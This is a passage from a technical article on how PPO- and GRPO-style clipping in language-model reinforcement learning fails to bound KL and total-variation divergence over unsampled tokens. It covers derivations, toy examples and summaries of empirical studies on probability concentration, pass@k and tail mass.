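The left side is the change in the merged category, and the right side is the sum of the changes in its members. Summing over all groups and halving gives the result, with equality only if the probabilities of the tokens in each group all move in the same direction.

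For KL, write μ_C and π_C for the group's total old and new probability. The group's contribution splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{y\in C}\mu(y)\log\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}=\mu_C\log\frac{\mu_C}{\pi_C}+\mu_C\sum_{y\in C}\frac{\mu(y)}{\mu_C}\log\frac{\mu(y)/\mu_C}{\pi(y)/\pi_C}$$

The merged divergence keeps only the first part. The sum in the second part is a KL divergence between the tokens' old and new shares of the group, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if every token in the group has the same ratio.

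Merging the other tokens into one outcome can drop nearly all of the KL. In the severe toy update, which cut the probability of *guess* to one in a million, the binary KL for *factor* is 0.005, while the true KL is about 2.3.

Averaging binary divergences over many states doesn't recover the divergence lost by grouping all the unsampled tokens together. Qi and colleagues track the average binary TV during training, which is the mean of |π − μ| over sampled tokens. For the toy model's first update, its expected value is 0.06, while the true TV is 0.10. The average of max(0, 1 − r) uses the same two probabilities per token, and its expected value is 0.10, matching the true TV.

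With top-K, merging hides only the movement of probability between tail tokens. Qi and colleagues bound the resulting gap in TV by half the sum of the tail's old and new probability. The smaller of the old and new probabilities is a tighter bound, because tail tokens can't give one another more probability than the tail held before the update, or receive more than it holds afterwards. If the tail grows from 0.01 to 0.20, the half-sum is 0.105, but the gap can't exceed 0.01. The merged category still includes the tail's growth.

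The top-K KL can be far below the full KL even when the top K tokens hold nearly all the probability. Zhou and colleagues call it an "extremely tight" lower bound because those tokens usually hold more than 99%. A small tail does keep the gap in TV small, but the gap in KL is the tail's old probability times the KL between the old and new distributions within the tail, which can be any size. Suppose the tail holds 0.01, and an update cuts the probability of tokens holding half of that by a factor of 1,000 and gives what they lose to the rest of the tail. The gap is 0.005 in TV but 0.031 in KL, which is about three times TRPO's limit and more than half of the 0.05 that Qi and colleagues allow per token.

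A single token's ratio can also give the wrong direction for an update, suggesting that it moves the policy away from the old one when it moves it closer. PPO stops an update only if it would push the ratio further from 1, and Qi and colleagues kept that rule when they replaced the ratio test with a divergence. Zhou and colleagues worked out how the KL changes after a gradient step on one sampled token, and their result includes both that token's change in probability and a sum over the whole vocabulary. After the severe toy update, *factor* has a ratio of 1.1 and a positive advantage, so PPO treats a further increase in its probability as a move away from the old policy. But the increase would lower the KL, because it would take probability from *expand*, which had risen too far.

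### Turning a KL budget into a clip range

Two methods start from a limit on the whole distribution and derive a clip range for the sampled token. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this for robots and Atari games, and Li and colleagues did it for language models with BandPO. Both ask how far one token's ratio can go if the KL at that state stays within a budget δ. Rescaling all the other tokens by a common factor costs the least KL, so the ratio goes furthest that way. With p as the token's old probability, the limits are then the two solutions for r of

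$$p\log\frac1r+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-rp}=\delta$$

For the budget of 0.05 that Li and colleagues recommend, solving it gives these ranges:

| Old probability | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | New probability at the two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 7.8 | 0.00002 to 0.08 |

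PPO's usual clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 in every row. BandPO is stricter than PPO for very likely tokens and much looser for rare ones. Wang and colleagues only widen PPO's range.

As with BandPO's TV range, a ratio inside these limits doesn't prove that the update is within the budget. In the severe toy update, the ratio of *factor* is well inside 0.69 to 1.31, but the KL is about 45 times the budget. In their proof, Li and colleagues treat the limit on the full KL as equivalent to the limit on the ratio, which is true only if the other tokens all change by the same factor. The left side of the equation is exactly the binary KL. BandPO's range and a binary KL mask with the same budget therefore block the same updates, and neither limits how the unsampled tokens divide their probability.

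Wang and colleagues prove that their wider clipping ranges leave the largest KL divergence at any sampled state the same as PPO's. Many policies maximize the clipped objective equally well, but the theorem compares only those with the least KL, in which the probabilities of the unsampled actions all change by the same factor. Nothing in the objective steers training toward those policies. In experiments on simulated robots, however, the wider ranges produced KL divergences similar to PPO's, and on four of six tasks training needed only about three fifths as many steps to reach a target score. Raising ε to 0.6 instead failed on most tasks.

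Li and colleagues also tested BandPO on four models, using three sets of competition mathematics problems. It raised average accuracy from 17.6% with ordinary clipping to 22.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 49.0% to 51.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the smaller model, about 20% of all clipping had been of upward moves by tokens with probabilities below 0.2, and BandPO cut that share to almost zero. These results favor a clip range that depends on the token's probability, but accuracy doesn't measure how much KL the unsampled tokens add.

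### Correction in the next round

The new policy generates the next round's responses, so it will sample the tokens that gained probability, and their rewards will then raise or lower their probabilities. After the severe toy update, *expand* has a probability of 0.45, so about seven of sixteen responses sampled from that state would use it. If the success rates after each token haven't changed, the average reward is now 0.62 and the advantage of *expand* is −0.22, so training lowers its probability again. On fresh data, the expected push on a token's logit is its probability times its advantage, so the correction is stronger when an update has moved more probability onto a bad token.

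This argument is much weaker for tokens that lost probability. If an update cut the probability of *factor*, the best choice, to one in a million, sixteen new responses would almost certainly not contain it, and its logit would receive almost no gradient. Its probability could recover only indirectly, when training penalizes the alternatives.

Correction also requires responses to differ in reward. If the misplaced probability makes every response to a prompt fail, each reward equals GRPO's group average, so all advantages are zero and the prompt provides no correction. Nothing restores the original probabilities, either, when probability has moved between tokens that lead to equally good answers.

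Training on old responses delays the correction. In their stability tests, Qi and colleagues took four gradient steps on each batch, so the last three steps had no new responses to reveal where the earlier steps had moved probability. Some systems generate responses while training, so the responses come from older weights. Li, Liu and colleagues list this lag among the causes of mismatch between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. If generation runs five updates behind, several more updates can push probability in the same direction before training receives any responses that reflect the shift.

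In theory, the ratio corrects for sampling from the old policy by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely. Suppose a bad token's probability has risen from one in a million to 0.2. If we sample 10,000 tokens from the old policy at such states, there is about a 1% chance that the bad token appears. If it does, PPO multiplies its gradient by 200,000, because clipping doesn't limit the ratio of a penalized token whose probability has risen. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues capped this weight at 5. In this example, that cap would prevent the enormous step but make the correction 40,000 times weaker.

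## Where an update actually sends the probability

The worst cases so far allow any new distribution that keeps the sampled ratios in range, but training reaches its new distribution by gradient steps. If each state had its own logits, a gradient step on one sampled token would multiply the probabilities of most unsampled tokens by nearly the same factor, and clipping would limit the whole distribution fairly well. A language model instead computes the logits of every state from the same weights, so steps taken for other tokens also change the probabilities in any given state.

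### One sampled token with free logits

Suppose the logits at one state are free parameters that no other state shares. For a sampled token u that clipping doesn't yet affect, PPO's term is rA. Its derivative is rA(1 − π(u)) with respect to the logit of u, and −rAπ(c) with respect to the logit of any other token c. Write λ for the step size times the advantage times the ratio, so that λ is positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. One gradient step then changes the logits by

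$$\Delta z=\lambda\,(e_u-\pi)$$

where e_u is a list with 1 for token u and 0 for every other token.

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. To first order, meaning that we ignore terms in λ², the change is

$$\Delta\pi(c)\approx\pi(c)\Big(\Delta z_c-\sum_b\pi(b)\,\Delta z_b\Big)$$

The average logit change is λ(π(u) − S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Substituting gives one formula for an unsampled token c and another for the sampled token:

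$$\Delta\pi(c)\approx\lambda\,\pi(c)\,\big(S-\pi(c)-\pi(u)\big)$$

$$\Delta\pi(u)\approx\lambda\,\pi(u)\,\big(1-2\pi(u)+S\big)$$

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) both derive these formulas. Zhang and colleagues also found that the formulas' predictions closely matched exact updates to randomly generated policies over 100 tokens.

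If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an update penalizes the second with λ = −0.5, then S, the sum of the squared probabilities, is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

| Token | Probability | Logit change | First-order change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likeliest | 0.6 | +0.30 | +0.132 | +0.119 |
| second, penalized | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.129 | −0.112 |
| third | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.003 | −0.007 |

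The most likely token gains all the probability that the penalty frees, plus a little from the third token. The third token's probability falls because its logit rises by less than the average of 0.08.

This large step cuts the penalized token's ratio to 0.63, which clipping can't prevent on a first step. With λ = −0.25, the ratio ends at about 0.80, the edge of the clip range, and the probabilities become 0.663, 0.2395 and 0.0975, giving a TV of 0.063. For a token with an old probability of 0.3 and a ratio of 0.8, the TV could be anything from 0.06 to 0.66, so the gradient step is close to the smallest update possible for that ratio.

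The effect is mild because the step multiplies the probabilities of unsampled tokens by similar factors. For two unsampled tokens c and d, the logarithms of their ratios differ by exactly λ(π(d) − π(c)). At λ = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities below 0.001 therefore change by the same factor to within 0.05%, so no single step of this kind can erase one tail token and raise another. The binary KL equals the full KL when all unsampled tokens change by the same factor, and the tail comes very close to this.

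With free logits, one draw per state and small steps, PPO's clip would therefore act much like a trust region. By the time clipping removed the sampled token's gradient, the probabilities of the other tokens would have changed little.

### Rare tokens move as a group

An unsampled token c moves in the same direction as the sampled token u if π(c) is below S − π(u), and in the opposite direction if π(c) is above it. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold the watershed.

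Rewarding a rare token can therefore raise the probability of other rare tokens. If the third token in the example is rewarded, the threshold is 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36, and the second token's probability of 0.3 is below it. With λ = 0.1, to first order, the third token gains 0.0126 and the second gains 0.0018, while the most likely token loses 0.0144.

The effect is much larger when one token dominates and many rare tokens share the rest of the probability. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.9, the sampled token has 0.001, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.099. A reward with λ = 0.1 raises the sampled token's probability by just under 20%, which is only 0.0002. It also raises every other rare token's probability by about 8%, which adds up to 0.008, some 40 times the sampled token's gain. This happens because the step lowers each unsampled logit in proportion to that token's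 probability, so almost all of the reduction falls on the dominant token and every rare token gains probability as a result.

Conversely, penalizing the same rare token with λ = −0.1 shrinks the whole tail by about 8% and moves that probability to the dominant token. Each tail token is rarely sampled, but the policy samples one of them on a tenth of its visits to this state. If most of those samples led to wrong answers, each penalty would shrink the whole tail, including tokens that would have led to right answers.

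### The squeeze toward the likeliest token

When the likeliest token isn't the sampled one, its probability is always above the watershed, S − π(u). S is the average of π(c) under the policy itself, so it can't exceed the largest probability, and subtracting π(u) makes it smaller still. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that, to first order, the likeliest token, if unsampled, always moves against the sampled token's advantage, becoming less likely when the advantage is positive and more likely when it is negative. They also prove that when the likeliest token is sampled, every other token moves against the sampled token's advantage.

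In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) study the *squeeze effect*, which occurs when an update penalizes a less likely token. By their lemma, the penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token's logit rises most. A token's probability can fall even when its logit rises, as the third token in the table shows, so the squeeze on probabilities is stronger than the lemma alone suggests.

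Peng and colleagues also argue that rewards favor the most likely token, because the policy samples it most often. But the expected update to a token's logit also depends on its advantage, so rewards concentrate the distribution when the most likely token is also better than average, which is common in a model that is already competent.

Peng and colleagues tracked the average log-probabilities of the first, second and third most likely tokens at each state over full training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easy math problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a harder set, using ordinary GRPO, a version with only the rewarded responses and one with only the penalized responses. GRPO moved the sampled tokens' average log-probability toward that of the most likely token. Training on rewarded responses alone moved it further, and training on penalized responses alone slowed the movement without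 stopping it.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO brought the most likely token's average log-probability close to 0, or a probability near 1. The averages for the second and third most likely tokens fell below −8 and −10, which correspond to typical probabilities below 0.0004 and 0.00005. These averages include the many positions where the model was almost certain before training, so they don't show how much the uncertain positions changed.

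Concentrating probability can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem in many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 25.8% to 41.7%, while pass@256 fell from 76.4% to 76.1%. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, pass@1 rose from 29.4% to 46.5% and pass@128 fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

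Peng and colleagues changed these results by changing where the update sends probability. Their method spreads 1% of each reward's push over the three most likely tokens and makes a penalty 10% stronger when it falls on the most likely token. It acts only on the 20% of tokens in each response where the model is least certain. With this small redirection, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.4% at pass@1 and 80.5% at pass@256, more than recovering what GRPO had lost. The gains over GRPO were smaller on the Llama model, at 0.7 and 1.3 points.

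The squeeze looks different when several tokens are about equally likely. RRV and colleagues analyze a state where N dominant tokens share nearly all the probability and an update penalizes one of them. They prove that the freed probability goes almost entirely to the other N − 1. For example, if two tokens have probability 0.495 each and the tail has 0.01 in total, the formula implies that a penalty on one token raises the other's probability about 5,000 times as much as the whole tail's.

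RRV and colleagues use this result to argue for teaching a model several ways of solving a problem before reinforcement learning. If a penalty on one approach moves probability to other sensible approaches, the model can then combine them. For each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems, they had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 64 correct solutions, each using a different strategy. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran GRPO.

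With sixteen strategies per problem, average pass@64 after GRPO was 48.1%, against 44.2% without the extra stage, and pass@1 was 18.4% against 16.9%. With two, four or eight strategies, pass@64 was slightly lower than without the extra stage. These accuracies are consistent with the proof but weak evidence for it, because training on varied solutions could help in other ways.

### Correct answers that the samples miss

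Raising the probability of a sampled correct token can lower the probability of correct tokens that weren't sampled. In the three-token example, suppose the first two tokens lead to correct answers and the third doesn't. If the first token is sampled and rewarded with λ = 0.1, it gains 0.0156, the second loses 0.0132 and the third loses 0.0024. The chance of a correct answer rises by 0.0024, less than a fifth of the second token's loss.

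Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, prove a version of this for a group of N responses to one prompt, treating each whole response as a single action. In their analysis, the total probability of correct responses can grow while the total probability of unsampled correct responses shrinks. They simulated a softmax policy over 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size. They also measured the share of the initial probability on correct actions that was held by actions whose probability ended at or above its starting value. This share stayed high for small and very large groups but collapsed for intermediate ones. It stayed near 1 with groups of 131,072, a size that is impractical for a language model.

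The dependence on group size comes from two opposing effects. Small groups often change nothing, because all their responses happen to earn the same reward. Large groups usually include the rare correct responses. Let q be the chance that a response is correct and τ the chance that it belongs to some rare correct type. The chance that a group gives a nonzero update but contains no response of the rare type is

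$$(1-\tau)^N-(q-\tau)^N-(1-q)^N$$

For q = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this is 0.45 with 2 responses, 0.71 with 4, 0.66 with 8, 0.44 with 16 and 0.19 with 32. Groups of 8 or 16 are common.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes. They measured how much training raised the negative log-likelihood of a fixed set of correct responses that had been unlikely under the original model. A larger rise means that those responses became less likely.

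| Responses per prompt | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@256 (%) | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The last column is the most direct evidence that training with groups of eight took probability away from correct responses the original model could already produce. Pass@256 is less direct, because pass@k can fall even when there are no alternative correct answers to lose. Plyusov and colleagues saw this during training on a maze task with only one correct path per maze. Some of the fall in language models may likewise come from problems the model stops solving altogether.

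F-GRPO gives less weight to a group's update when more of its responses are correct. With eight responses per prompt, it raised pass@256 to 70.3% and pass@1 to 38.6%, and rare correct responses lost less likelihood. It reduces the updates that are most likely to reinforce what the model already does well, but it doesn't constrain any unsampled token.

### When the right token has almost no probability

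Each token's change in the formula is proportional to its own probability, so a token with probability near zero gains almost nothing, however good it is. Zhang and colleagues traced a training failure to this in on-policy distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student writes responses, and each sampled token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. The resulting update has the same form as PPO's unclipped update.

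The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, end responses with different special tokens. The teacher gives the student's ending token a very low probability, so training penalizes it heavily. The student gives almost no probability to the teacher's ending token and so almost never samples it. The penalty moves probability to tokens that continue the text. After 200 training steps, 95% of the student's training responses ran to the length limit, and many repeated themselves.

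When Zhang and colleagues treated the two ending tokens as the same, only 25% of responses reached the limit. They then put a constant heavy penalty on five ordinary tokens, including "The" and "So", one per run. Each time, the student stopped using the token, switched to others that the teacher also accepted, and lost only a little accuracy. Where a penalty sends probability matters most when all the tokens already likely at that state are wrong.

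### Updates made for other tokens

If the logits are free parameters, a sampled token's own gradient can barely change its probability p when p is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues show that the first-order change lies between λp(1 − p)² and twice that, so at p = 0.99 it is at most 0.0002λ. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80, Qi and colleagues' example of a large shift inside the clip range, would need a single step with λ between −160 and −320. Large shifts do occur in training, so most of the change must come from something other than the token's own gradient.

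It comes from shared weights. In its last layer, a language model computes the logit of token c at state s as the inner product of a weight vector for that token and a hidden vector h(s), which the earlier layers compute from the text so far. Suppose another response samples token u′ at a state s′, and consider only the resulting change in the last layer. By the same gradient as before, the logit of c at state s changes by

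$$\Delta z_c(s)=\lambda'\,\big(\mathbf 1[c=u']-\pi(c\mid s')\big)\;h(s')\cdot h(s)$$

where 1[c = u′] is 1 if c is the token sampled at s′ and 0 otherwise. If the two hidden vectors point the same way, as they tend to in similar contexts, the sample at s′ moves the probabilities at s much as if the policy had sampled u′ there.

In one example, a state has three possible tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy sampled only the most likely one. Two other responses pass through similar states with the same probabilities. One samples the third token and gets a reward, and the other samples the second and gets a penalty. If λ′ times the inner product is 0.5 for the reward and −0.5 for the penalty, the logits at the first state change by 0, −0.5 and +0.5, and the probabilities become 0.634, 0.192 and 0.174.

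The sampled token's ratio is 1.06, well within the clip range, but the second token has lost 36% of its probability and the third has gained 74%. The total variation distance is 0.108, of which the sampled token accounts for 0.034. The KL divergence is 0.045, more than four times the limit TRPO used in its robot experiments, while the binary KL, which compares the sampled token with all the others combined, is only 0.0024. At each of the other two states, clipping could stop the push once the ratio left the range, but at this state the objective has no term for the second or third token.

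Pushes from elsewhere can also move a sampled token that clipping has already cut off. Wang and colleagues prove this in a theorem in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*. Take a sample t whose ratio is outside the clip range, so that its own term has zero gradient. Let ∇L be the gradient of the whole objective and ∇r_t the gradient of that sample's ratio, both with respect to the network's weights. If

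$$\langle\nabla L,\nabla r_t\rangle\,A_t>0$$

then every sufficiently small gradient step moves the ratio further outside the range. The proof takes the derivative of the ratio along the step, which is the inner product in the condition. If the advantage is positive, the inner product must be positive too, so the ratio rises from a value already above 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, the ratio falls from a value already below 1 − ε.

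The condition holds when the samples still inside the clip range have gradients similar to the clipped sample's. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one, can have the same effect after the clipped sample's own gradient has vanished. Wang and colleagues checked more than a million samples on benchmark control tasks and found that the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, although the clip range ended at 1.2. Wang and colleagues tested small networks for robot control and similar problems, but the theorem applies to any policy that shares weights between states.

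Zhang and colleagues measured the same interference in language models. For a batch of sampled tokens, write h_i for the gradient of token i's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. To first order, one plain gradient step changes the log-probability of token i by

$$\text{step size}\times\Big(A_i\,\lVert h_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}A_j\,\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\Big)$$

The term before the sum is the effect of the token's own update, which always has the sign of its advantage. The sum is the combined effect of all other tokens in the batch. When Zhang and colleagues updated the model on a single position, the token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage nearly 100% of the time. This rate fell as they added positions, and in ordinary distillation runs it was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

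A few tokens caused much of the interference. Among 200 positions examined at step 100, the student's ending token had an advantage of −22.5 and supplied 32% of all the influence that positions had on one another. The formula was checked by removing single positions from the update and measuring what changed. For the strongest fifth of the interactions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.94.

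Interference this strong may be partly specific to distillation, where the size of a token's advantage is unbounded. In GRPO, all tokens in a response normally share one advantage of moderate size. PPO's clipping would also remove some tokens' own contributions to the update, but the unclipped contributions from other tokens would still affect those tokens' probabilities.

They also compared token probabilities at the same states before and after training, for sampled tokens and for unsampled tokens among the student's or teacher's most likely choices. At similar starting values, the probabilities of the two groups changed by similar amounts, even though only sampled tokens appear in the objective.

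### Shifts over a whole training run

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured the cumulative effect of reinforcement learning on language models' next-token distributions. They compared the original and trained models' distributions at every position in responses written by the trained model. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between the two and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

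Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a wider upper clip limit and no penalty for moving away from the original model. On responses to problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses, changed many more positions.

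At most positions, hundreds of updates left the distribution about where it started, so individual updates there must have moved it little or canceled one another. Meng and colleagues counted the remaining positions as divergent because their Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1. That divergence can't exceed log 2 times the total variation distance, so at least 14% of the probability must have moved at each of these positions.

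Training mostly moved probability among tokens that the original model already rated highly. At divergent positions, the trained model's most likely token had been among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The original model had given that token a probability below 0.01 in only about 5% of cases for DAPO, and almost never for SimpleRL. This fits the formula, in which each token's change is proportional to its probability and a penalty sends most of the freed probability to the other likely tokens.

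The measure barely reflects changes in the tail. Meng and colleagues computed their main results after discarding each model's least likely tokens, as their sampling settings do. They found the same sparsity when they estimated the full distributions, but a complete change in a tail holding 0.01 of the probability would add less than 0.007 to the divergence. Such a change would increase the KL divergence much more.

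Changes at a few positions account for most of the difference in performance between the SimpleRL model and the original model. Meng and colleagues let the SimpleRL model write responses but had the original model choose the token at positions where the two models strongly diverged. Replacing about 29 tokens per response, or 5%, cut accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 25.5% to below 8.3%, about the original model's level. When the original model wrote the responses and the SimpleRL model chose about 38 tokens in each, accuracy rose from 8.2% to over 25%. The average divergence over all positions would still be tiny in these models.

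These shifts were also uneven along the response. The mean divergence was highest near the beginning, where many responses to a prompt still share a state. Meng and colleagues compared checkpoints of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with DAPO. The largest divergences grew faster than the rest, so the change became more concentrated as training went on.

They also trained that model with two upper clip limits, 1.2 and 1.28. The tighter limit left more positions nearly unchanged but produced larger divergences at the positions that changed most. It also left the trained and original models with fewer tokens in common in the lower ranks of the likely choices. This comparison covers only one model, and the effect may not hold elsewhere. But if clipping the sampled tokens' ratios limited the whole distribution at each state, the tighter limit should have made the largest shifts smaller.

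## How much probability lies outside the sampled token in real models

The worst cases above depend on how much probability the old policy gave the tokens it didn't sample, which can't be determined from vocabulary size alone. On average, trained language models put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, but this varies widely between positions. A model is almost certain of about half its tokens and quite unsure of perhaps a fifth.

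### The mass held by the likeliest tokens

Becker and colleagues limit the divergence at each token without storing the old policy's full distributions. From the 64 most likely tokens at each position, their method keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches 0.99999. It also keeps the sampled token, however unlikely. When they trained Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, most models needed only 5 to 10 tokens per position on average, and larger models tended to need fewer.

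The number of tokens needed can vary widely between positions even if the average is 5 to 10. For example, the average would be 7.6 if four fifths of positions needed one token and the rest needed 34. Where the model is very unsure, 64 tokens may hold much less than 0.99999 of the probability, but the method still drops the rest.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on open-ended requests, with rewards from a second model that predicts human preferences, and tracked the combined probability of the 20 most likely tokens, averaged over positions. This average rose from 99.4% at the start to 99.9% after 100 training steps, so the share outside the top 20 fell from 0.6% to 0.1%, which fits the shift of probability toward the most likely token. The starting 0.6% is 600 times the cutoff that Becker and colleagues chose, but a few positions with flat distributions can account for most of such an average,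 and open-ended writing probably has more of these positions than mathematics.

Neither figure measures the probability outside the sampled token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the top 20 tokens hold all the probability, but sampling one of the two still leaves 0.4 or 0.6 on the other. The coverage figures show that most of the unsampled probability is on a few likely alternatives, but the amount depends on how certain the model is at each position.

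### Near-certain positions and uncertain ones

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, sampling from its unmodified probabilities, and collected more than a million response tokens. At each token they computed the entropy H of the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary. H was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%.

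An entropy can be turned into a limit on the unsampled mass. After one draw, the average unsampled mass at a state is 1 − S, where S is again the sum of the squared probabilities. S is also the average probability of the drawn token. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log S is at least −H, and

$$1-S\ \le\ 1-e^{-H}$$

| Entropy at the position | Share of positions | Upper limit on the average unsampled mass |
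|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 50.6% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.672 | about 29.4% | 0.49 |
| above 0.672 | 20% | close to 1 |

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of about 0.67, right at the edge of the top fifth, and an average unsampled mass of 0.48. A three-way split of 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11 has nearly the same entropy and an average unsampled mass of 0.37. A distribution with 0.958 on one token and the rest spread evenly over the other 151,935 would also reach an entropy of 0.672, with an average unsampled mass of only 0.08, but the coverage figures make such a flat tail unlikely.

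The near-certain half of positions can add at most 0.005 to the average unsampled mass over all positions. If the uncertain fifth had an average unsampled mass of 0.3, it would add 0.06, twelve times as much. If every sampled ratio stays within a clip range of 0.2, the largest possible TV averages at most 0.21 over the draws at a near-certain position, nearly all of it from the sampled token. At a position where two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it averages 0.58, most of it from unsampled tokens.

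A fifth still amounts to nearly 3,300 positions in a response of 16,384 tokens, the most that Qi and colleagues allowed in their larger experiments.

Wang and colleagues also found that, among common tokens, those with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect steps of an argument, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Clipping therefore often leaves the most probability unconstrained at positions where the sampled token sets the next step of the reasoning.

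Training doesn't much change which positions are most uncertain. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps, had the trained model answer questions from six mathematics benchmarks, and computed the entropy at every position of its responses under both models. The two models' most uncertain 20% of positions overlapped by 86.67%, where chance would give 20%. Entropy mostly rose at positions where the base model was already uncertain, and hardly changed at the others. This differs from the sharpening that Qi and colleagues saw, perhaps because DAPO's wider upper clip limit lets unlikely tokens gain more.

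In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the near-certain positions from the objective by keeping the gradient only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Clipping then didn't limit even the sampled tokens at the other 80% of positions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 70.7% accuracy on the six benchmarks, against 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion one. The smallest model did much worse when trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy.

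These runs are good evidence that near-certain positions don't need their own limit. Training changed those positions only through the shared weights, and the changes did no visible harm. But Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and entropy, so they would have missed a shift that left both intact.

### Whether the tail can be ignored

In the run by Qi and colleagues, 0.1% of the probability lay outside the top 20 tokens after 100 steps. If an update erased this tail completely, the TV would be 0.001. Common sampling settings remove more than that by design. When Qi and colleagues tested their models on the AIME, they sampled only from the smallest set of tokens holding 95% of the probability, so moving probability among the tokens outside that set couldn't affect the next token. Becker and colleagues gained nothing from tracking up to 256 tokens per position instead of 64.

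Even a small tail probability per token can produce many tail tokens in a long response. At 0.1% per token, a response of 16,384 tokens contains about 16 tail tokens on average. At the 0.6% that Qi and colleagues measured before training, it contains about 98. At the cutoff of 0.00001 that Becker and colleagues used, there is about one tail token in every six responses. The 0.1% and 0.6% come from open-ended requests, whose responses are usually much shorter, so applying them to long mathematical responses is an extrapolation. PPO trains on tail tokens as it does on any others. As the softmax formulas showed, rewarding one rare token can raise the whole tail's probability by many times that token's own gain, and a penalty can lower it.

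Per-token shifts also add up along a response. If we pair the random draws of a policy and a copy of it that never picks a tail token so that they agree as often as possible, the two agree with probability 0.999 at each position, but the chance that they agree on all 16,384 tokens is less than one in ten million. Performance bounds that sum the TV along a response also grow with its length. Many of the differences would be harmless, though, such as starting a sentence in the twenty-first most likely way.

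The old tail also doesn't limit the new one, as shown by the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 within the clip range. But it is hard to raise the tail from 0.001 to 0.2 using only samples from that state. The gap between the most likely token's logit and the tail's would have to shrink by about 5.5. With free logits and a step of λ = 0.1, each reward for a tail token shrinks the gap by at most 0.1, so it would take nearly 60 such rewards, and the policy draws a tail token only once in a thousand visits to the state. An increase that large would have to come from updates made for other states.

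Wang and colleagues have some evidence of what happens when the tail gains probability. They raised the sampling temperature, which divides all logits by a constant and so flattens the distribution, either only at the uncertain positions or only at the others. Raising it at the uncertain positions worked much better than raising it at the others, where the model could start to write nonsense. Near-certain positions are fragile because a higher temperature multiplies a small tail. If one token has probability 0.99 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.01 equally, a temperature of 1.5 raises the tail to 0.32. The experiment changed sampling rather than training, and it affected every near-certain position at once.

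The averages can't rule out damage at a few positions. A mean tail of 0.1% could come from every position having a tail of 0.1%, or from one position in a thousand having a completely flat distribution and the rest having no tail. In the second case, a response of 16,384 tokens would contain about 16 flat positions. The 99.9% figure also refers to the 20 tokens that are most likely at that point in training, so a token that climbs out of the tail becomes one of the 20 and raises the coverage. Such climbs are uncommon but do happen, as Meng and colleagues found when they compared original and trained models.

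The error estimate that Becker and colleagues give for dropping the tail has the same gap. They prove that the full KL exceeds the KL of their shortened distributions by at most about

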